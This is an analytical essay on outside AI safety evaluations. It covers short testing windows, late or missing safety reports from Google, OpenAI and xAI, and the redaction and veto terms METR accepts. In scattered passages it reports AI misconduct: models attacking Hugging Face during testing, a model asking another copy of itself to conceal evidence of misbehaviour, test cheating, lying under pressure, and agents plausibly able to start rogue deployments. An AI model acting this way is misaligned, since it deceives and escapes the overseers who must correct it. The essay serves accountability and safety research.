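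Testing time dropped sharply between 2023 and 2025 and has shown no clear trend since. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, about as long as it had with o3. The figures aren't strictly comparable because some count days of access and others count days of work, and evaluators who didn't disclose their testing windows may have had shorter or longer ones. All the reported windows from 2025 and 2026 are well short of the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

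Time is only one part of access. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that OpenAI had shared more than usual about GPT-5 in August 2025, which, along with better methods, allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". Charnock and colleagues agree that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, though rushed evaluators may not be able to use everything they receive.

Companies have real reasons to resist longer testing windows. Their staff must support the outside testers, and waiting 20 business days after finishing a model delays sales by about a month. If a company starts testing earlier to avoid that delay, the testers may get a version that differs too much from the one customers will use.

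### Days instead of weeks in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported much the same complaint in July 2026. Some testers said they had far less time before release than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one access point to the model with other testers, and they soon reached the company's limit on how much anyone could send through it.

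A cap like this can reduce how much testing fits in a window even if the dates don't change. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly when given more than about 5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At that budget, 385 runs need about 1.9 billion tokens. If the access point allowed a hypothetical million tokens a minute, one evaluator could finish in 32 hours. Four evaluators sharing it equally would each need more than five days, which is most of a one-week window. A bug that forced them to start again would use up the rest.

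Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a company had asked for a tougher version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have had to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. An evaluator who needs to be invited back is in a weak position to demand another two weeks of testing, or to tell readers that the last testing period was too short.

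This is informed opinion from someone who has worked in the field, but it doesn't show that companies shorten testing windows to get milder results. A rushed company with too few staff to support testers would also give them little time. Axios also didn't name the companies or say how many testers were affected. Taken with the table, the article is good evidence that the problem persisted into 2026, but weak evidence that it had worsened across the industry.

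### Whether the launch is the right moment to test

Some evaluators think the argument over testing windows is about the wrong date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but argues that a powerful AI model can do damage before anyone buys it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its makers didn't intend, during training or internal use. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure and monitor their models earlier, and to disclose more about unreleased models.

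*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) similarly argued that companies will use their most advanced AI systems internally first. Co-author Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, went further in a 2026 post quoted by Axios: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing. More time before launch would not have prevented it, and more testing in the same poorly contained environment could have given the models more chances to attack.

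For its forecasts about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use 60 days before release. On that assumption, a tester who arrives two weeks before launch misses the first 46 days. A tester given the EU code's 20 business days, about four weeks, would still miss the first 32. If the company delays the launch to allow a longer window, the model just spends more time in internal use.

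However, short windows can still be harmful. Customers can't use a model for cybercrime or weapons work until they have access to it, so evaluators should still find out how much it would help them before launch. METR acknowledged this in 2025, when it called pre-deployment testing probably necessary but insufficient. Earlier access could relieve the pressure on the final window. Evaluators who have known a model for months could build their tests and practise their elicitation on checkpoints, then use the last two weeks to check that the finished version behaves the same way. Critics would then have less reason to object to the length of the final window than to how late outsiders first see the model.

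METR has moved some of its work away from launch dates. It lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, from February to March and from August to October, and now asks developers for evidence about incidents and AI agents inside their companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue AI deployment there. An outsider could not do that through a rate-limited connection in the week before a launch.

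Testing internal models requires much more cooperation from the company than a conventional test does, so it worsens the dependence that Chan described. There is also no public launch to prompt publication. Outsiders notice when a company launches a model without a safety report, but few would know that an internal model had been tested. By Dye's reasoning, a company can most easily withhold a bad result in that situation.

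## Safety reports that come late or not at all

In 2025 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI all launched products with a late safety report, no report, or a report on a weaker version. If simple unravelling worked, such cases would be rare. Each case has an innocent explanation and a commercial one, and telling them apart often depends on a date that only the company knows.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

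Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn). A day later Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because this was an "experimental" release.

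Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. By then it was calling the release a "preview". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, describes the preview as essentially the same as the earlier version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his complaint that it left out key results, such as whether testers had managed to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

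On 28 April Google added 17 pages of results. According to TIME, Google found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but judged that they were not yet dangerous. Google also disclosed for the first time that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.

On 29 August PauseAI's UK branch published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. They wanted a timetable for future reports, and the name of every outside tester with the dates of its tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" during development. But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute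 only after the release on 25 March.

Without that date, Google's reply suggests that government testers examined the model before the public got it. Google may have meant later versions of Gemini 2.5, in which case the reply is accurate. But a tester who gets a model after the public does can't influence the decision to release it.

### Whether "experimental" excuses the delay

Doshi argued that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model and publishes a card with the production version. This is reasonable in principle, because if a model will change within weeks, a detailed report on the first version soon describes something nobody uses.

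The release wasn't limited, though. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's account, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google's *The latest AI news we announced in April* reports that the company soon put Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental into its research assistant for paying subscribers too.

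The White House promise makes no exception for experimental releases, and judging by Google's own advertising, Gemini 2.5 Pro was powerful enough to be covered. Google has a better defence in that the promise sets no deadline, and it did eventually publish. The Seoul text leaves more room to exempt experimental releases, because it calls for companies to assess risks before "deploying" a model. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, a company could let the whole public use a model before testing it. Google never argued this, and insisted that it had tested the model beforehand. The lawmakers still asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access.

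In its timeline, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the commitment to assess risks, but of explicitly violating the commitment to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part. The charge about governments is the stronger one. Google could have answered it in April with one sentence stating that the UK institute hadn't tested the model before release, but it took until late August, 157 days after the launch. The time needed to write up test results doesn't explain that delay. An innocent explanation would be that the institute had asked for confidentiality, which either party could confirm.

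Bankston suggested that the card was late either because Google hadn't finished testing when it released the model or because it had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had access. Google may also have finished the tests but been slow to write them up. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* gives some support to a commercial explanation by citing a Wired article, which reported that several reviewers had quit Google because they felt it hadn't fully addressed their concerns about launches. Dated records of the test runs would settle most of this. If the tests behind the April results ended before 25 March, Google had the results for weeks before publishing them. If they ended in April, its statement about testing before release was incomplete.

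The hacking result fits Verrecchia's theory, which predicts that late reports contain worse news than prompt ones. But this is one case, and companies with arguably worse news were publishing it. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon help people build biological weapons.

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. It said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but didn't publish the safety report until 22 days later, according to TIME. The report may have taken longer because this was a new kind of product with new risks, or OpenAI may have wanted to start selling the product and seen no reason to wait for the report.

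OpenAI published a report with o3 and o4-mini two months later, so it can have one ready at launch when it plans to. The three-week delay therefore wasn't simply the time needed to write the report. The product's change history would help show whether the delay affected users. If OpenAI added safeguards between the launch and the report, early users had less protection than the report describes. Otherwise, the delay only affected what outsiders knew.

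In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This is a better argument than Google's, since the White House promise covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. It also makes some sense for safety, because if a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one probably does too.

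Showing that a new model is less capable than an existing one can address concerns about its dangerous capabilities, but not about its behaviour. xAI defended the release of its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 partly by arguing that it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the coding model was dishonest 71.9% of the time on a test of lying under pressure, above xAI's own limit of 50%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 43% for the stronger Grok 4. Outsiders know about the coding model's higher rate only because xAI published a model card for it.

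OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would hold back a release, and that without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The commercial explanation is that a report takes staff time and could only bring bad news about a product already on sale. Outsiders could largely check OpenAI's reason by running the same tests on GPT-4.1 and o3. It would hold up if GPT-4.1 scored lower on dangerous tasks and refused harmful requests about as often.

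### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. It had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no answer from the company about whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the results would have called for more safeguards.

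xAI's model card bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. (TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published nothing, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI posted it after that date.) In it, xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71%, while human experts score about 22%. xAI wrote that it had added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

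So for six weeks, outsiders didn't know that Grok 4 beat experts on this test or whether any filters were running. The card doesn't show what the filters were doing in July, because xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", which may differ from the versions it launched. xAI credited much of Grok 4's good behaviour to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. xAI had changed that prompt soon after launch, when it found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

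The delay may simply reflect inexperience, since xAI had published no such report for earlier Grok models. There may also be a commercial explanation, that xAI launched before its biology safeguards were ready or didn't want the virology score in the launch coverage. It would be most useful to know when the filters went live. If they were running on 9 July, xAI probably knew about the risk, dealt with it and was slow to write it up.

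Microsoft, which resells Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, disclosed on its *Grok 4* page for customers that its own tests had found the model less aligned than others it offered there, with a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft sells many developers' models, so a bad result for Grok 4 hurts its business less than xAI's.

xAI then started to publish cards more regularly. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company stated that it had evaluated specific safety behaviours before release, which it hadn't stated for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November.

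### Stronger versions covered by a weaker version's tests

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for complex tasks, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, including biological research. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0%.

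They had found the problem by accident. They mistakenly ran a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000, and the scores were surprisingly high. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results for Pro, they found none.

They corrected their post after readers objected. The innocent explanation for Pro having no system card of its own is that it is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best, and that OpenAI has handled Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro. One reader took OpenAI's view to be that if the underlying model is safe, anything built around it is safe too.

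Extra attempts can make a big difference, however. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. A system that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a successful one will complete the task

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

of the time. Real systems recognise success less reliably, so the true figure lies somewhere between 30% and 94%, depending on how easy the task is to check.

OpenAI previously tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because extra attempts can raise scores and because the model was near the company's "High" danger threshold. It has also built repeated attempts into some of its ordinary tests. For GPT-5.5, it allowed 12 attempts at each of a set of hacking challenges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Such a test already captures much of what a Pro version could add.

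The commercial explanation is that OpenAI advertises Pro's higher benchmark scores, while testing Pro separately for danger would be expensive and could produce unwelcome results. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can check whether this matters by running both versions on the same tests. Mahajan and the co-author thought Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They worried more that researchers would underestimate how dangerous the best systems had become.

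Other companies leave similar gaps. Grok 4.20 can work as a single agent or as several agents together, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives weapons and hacking results only for the single agent. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes some new results, including hacking ability at Google's alert threshold, but refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. This roughly follows Google's 2025 promise to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned at the time that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

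### How typical these cases are

The best-known cases are not a representative sample of late or missing safety reports. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more systematic. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table gives each company's overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D, and its grade for risk assessment. The last column shows, based on the institute's evidence, how many of five dangers each company had published tests for on its flagship model. The five dangers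 are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation.

| Company | Flagship model | Overall score | Risk assessment | Dangers with published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C+ | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C+ | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | 4 |
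| Z.ai | GLM 5 | 0.88 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | F | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | D− | 4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | 0 |

Four of the nine companies had published no tests for any of these dangers. Z.ai reported a score on a hacking benchmark, but as a measure of ability rather than risk. The companies that reporters criticise for late or thin reports therefore disclose more than several of their competitors. Three of the four are Chinese, and the fourth, Mistral, is French. The institute notes that Chinese companies operate under a different system, in which binding rules and government standards matter more than public promises.

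The count measures only whether tests exist. xAI has tests for four dangers, but the same two tests, on deception and sycophancy, count towards two of them. One of the experts saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as evidence that the voluntary system is eroding, but the pledges the experts saw weakening were promises to pause development, not promises to publish. All three leading companies scored best on information sharing, where Anthropic received a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−.

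The index has several limits as evidence about safety reports. None of its indicators measures how long after launch a report came out. The institute can't verify what companies publish and has to assume it's true. Nor can it easily distinguish a company that ran no tests from one that ran them and didn't disclose them, which is the problem Dye described. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. One indicator under information sharing asks whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it's safe, so the grade partly reflects a company's policy views. The institute also graded xAI on Grok 4.1, although the card for Grok 4.20 had come out eight weeks before the cut-off.

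The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and secretive companies such as xAI. The index is only a rough guide to safety reporting, because much of the score concerns other things. The researchers suggested that the large frontier developers get middling scores because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

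In the second half of 2026, Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on launch day. xAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and then a card for Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.6 card gives results for the final deployed version unless otherwise stated. Two companies are too few to show a trend, and a published card may still have been late. When xAI wrote its Grok 4.20 card in April, the model was already available in its apps. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than launch.

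## What evaluators accept in return for access

A company that lets an outside evaluator test an unreleased model or read its internal data can attach conditions that give the company four powers over the resulting report.

An AI developer can grant or refuse access, which gives an evaluator hoping for another invitation a reason to be polite in the report. It can set the scope, and so decide which question the evaluator answers. It can redact facts from a finished report while leaving the conclusions in place. It can also require its approval before publication, which lets it block a report or make approval conditional on changes.

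Payment is a fifth power and, unlike the other four, it affects the evaluator's finances rather than a particular text. A company can hold the other four over an evaluator it doesn't pay, as OpenAI once did with METR, so refusing money from AI companies removes only one of the five. A company could also pay for an evaluation and have no say in what the evaluator published, although it would still have chosen whom to pay.

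### The early pilots

METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a later post, explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody had formally agreed to consider them when deciding whether to launch. The team couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed both limits in its system card and wrote that the team would need to overcome them to reliably judge the released model's risky abilities.

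METR wrote the post because people had started calling it an auditor. It said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not provide meaningful oversight. The misunderstanding was convenient for the companies because readers who believed METR was overseeing the companies would be reassured by its silence.

### Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff

By August 2025, METR was publishing its own report on GPT-5, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. They also had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In exchange, METR got the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI.

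METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would check for confidential information and trade secrets and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. Because the understanding was informal, it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR remained free to publish anything based solely on information that is now public, so OpenAI could not have hidden for long what outsiders can measure on the released model. OpenAI's power over what METR published mattered most for the internal incidents, which nobody else could have reported.

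METR still reported some of those incidents, including a type in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also wrote that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's staff therefore approved a text with unwelcome findings in it, which supports METR's account of what the review was for. However, communications staff took part in the check for trade secrets, which is a little odd because their usual job is to look after the company's image. This may mean nothing, since companies often send everything they publish through that department.

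METR argues for accepting these terms because companies will share technical details only if those details stay confidential, and because, without the friction of formal oversight, both sides can more easily work out how outside testing should run. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

### A report that no company could veto

METR got better terms for a larger project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means,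 motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits and added some information in response to their comments.

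METR made other concessions to get this. A company could withdraw until it had approved the release of any of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. The order of the steps suggests that a company could read METR's private assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. If six companies had joined and the two with the most alarming private reports had left, readers would have seen only the four less alarming cases, without knowing that two had left. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms readers could not have known if it had. Dye described this situation, in which outsiders don't know whether a result exists.

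The option to leave also gave each company some leverage over redactions, because METR would have lost one of its four participants if a company had left. METR acknowledged that it set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgment. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without readers being told.

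METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It sometimes dropped a claim that would have made a company look bad, on the grounds that it couldn't firmly defend the claim and that its main assessment didn't depend on it. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR said it still stands by its claims and conclusions.

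This is stronger evidence than METR's disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR said who held a power but denied that it had changed anything that mattered. Here METR said that the relationship had influenced the process. The influence may still have been harmless, since any careful author drops weak claims that don't bear on the argument. That depends on whether METR was as strict with weak claims that flattered the companies, which it didn't say. Suppose a draft has ten shaky claims, five flattering and five unflattering. An author who cuts all five unflattering claims and only two of the flattering ones leaves three shaky claims that all favour the companies, even though each cut was reasonable.

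Avoiding comparisons probably hurts readers more. METR chose to do so for this project, since its staff rules don't require it. METR tells employees to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company's model comes close to some ability, but it lets them say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. A company that fears coming last may be more willing to take part if there are no comparisons, and METR could reasonably prefer four participants without a ranking to one or two with one. But unravelling depends on comparison, because a company with good internal monitoring gains by revealing it only if readers can see that a rival's is worse. When METR reports that agents in the industry could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, the company with the weakest defences shares the blame equally with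 the others.

### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It lists foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, from a grant of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. According to METR's *Updates*, by 14 August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

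AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use for research, engineering and evaluations, but METR could probably pay for much of this itself. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the roughly 1.9 billion tokens needed to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would cost $19,000, and $71 million would pay for more than 3,000 such evaluations. METR can't buy early access to an unreleased model, its raw reasoning or the company's incident records. It therefore depends on the companies mostly for access, and more donations won't change that.

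METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI companies' staff. Beth Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, along with its free use of models. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

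Barnes also wrote that METR has to compete with the companies for researchers, which she presented as a reason to donate. This competition implies another conflict of interest that no funding rule can prevent, because someone reviewing a company's safety case may want to work there one day. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessment they affect, as it did with the admissions in the Frontier Risk Report. Those admissions give readers a reason to discount the report somewhat, but don't indicate by how much.

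A reader who commented on METR's summary of that report took a bleaker view: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was surely true of the GPT-4 pilot, but it is less clearly true now. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so they need credible ones, and METR has enough money to survive a refusal. But a company that dislikes METR's terms can still look for a more accommodating evaluator.

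### The review that Anthropic could have blocked

An evaluator given access by a developer can still publish criticism of that developer's safety claims. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact parts of it, but did neither.

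Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR concluded that the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

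Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that it had contacted them, and that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it contacted only people whose answers suggested danger, so if employees on both sides had misread the question, it would have caught only the mistakes that made the model look more capable. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

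Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never answered the question. METR pointed out that an accurate version would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR learned this from private correspondence with Anthropic, so it was the sort of detail a company could have tried to redact.

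METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR likewise said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incident. Reviewers can't have this kind of evidence before launch.

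Anthropic saw the criticisms well before the public did. METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of the review on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood. In the other, METR dropped one significant and one minor criticism because it assumed that Anthropic would correct the claim about the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published both versions on 8 May.

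METR recommends the original version of its review because it covers the report as METR received it. The original's summary records a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the updated summary records none. If METR had published only the update, Anthropic would have got a cleaner review by fixing what METR caught, and readers would not have learned about the mistake. They need to know about it partly to judge the chapters METR didn't check. The review left out Anthropic's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

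One objection is that a veto makes this sort of evidence unreliable, because the public sees only the reviews that a company lets through. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. Suppose that 30% of reviews are harsh, that the company blocks all of those, and that a tenth of mild reviews never appear for some dull reason. If readers know about a review and it never comes out, the chance that it was harsh is

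0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%

Now suppose that readers don't know which companies are under review, and only one company in ten is. The chance that any given company with no published review has blocked a harsh one is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.37) ≈ 3%

A company can't easily veto a publicly known review without embarrassment. For a company with something to hide, the option to withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report may have been more useful than a veto, even though METR was right to regard the loss of the veto as progress.

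The May review is a limited counterexample because METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. A company can tolerate that more easily than a reviewer's judgement that it has crossed a danger threshold.

### What happened when the veto went away

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, as fairly light work that relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The old terms applied, so Anthropic could again veto or redact it. The company made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review, though it made minor changes in response to feedback.

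In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team access like an employee's and said METR would publish its results, though Anthropic kept the right to redact them. It argued that evaluators could see what the public can't, such as details of computing power and training, and report reasoned conclusions about the risks. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and used its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

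The results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

METR had also seen the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa, a consultant, compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97,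 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true, but more reassuring than "roughly two". Outsiders could only have learned this from an evaluator who had read both versions and was able to write about the difference.

Anthropic got to redact evidence in return for giving METR access. In the second November publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

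The table compares the terms that METR has described.

| METR's work | Company's power over the text | What the company did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 and Claude pilots | METR had no right to disclose its findings | OpenAI described the GPT-4 work in its own system card |
| Review of Anthropic's automated-research section, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of non-public information and silent exit, but no veto | Removed some supporting details |
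| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval by communications and legal staff | METR reports no change to conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

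Anthropic redacted nothing from the May and October reviews, when it also had a veto. It redacted a great deal from the November review, most likely because METR had seen far more secrets by then. Anthropic now has less control over METR's verdict, but the public can check less of the reasoning behind it.

Redaction matters more when the verdict is uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the headline result that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. A year of progress at the earlier rate would therefore take about nine months at the low end of the range and four months at the high end. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible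 interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Outsiders can accept a result without seeing the data if experts agree on the method, but otherwise they have to trust the judgment of the people who reached it.

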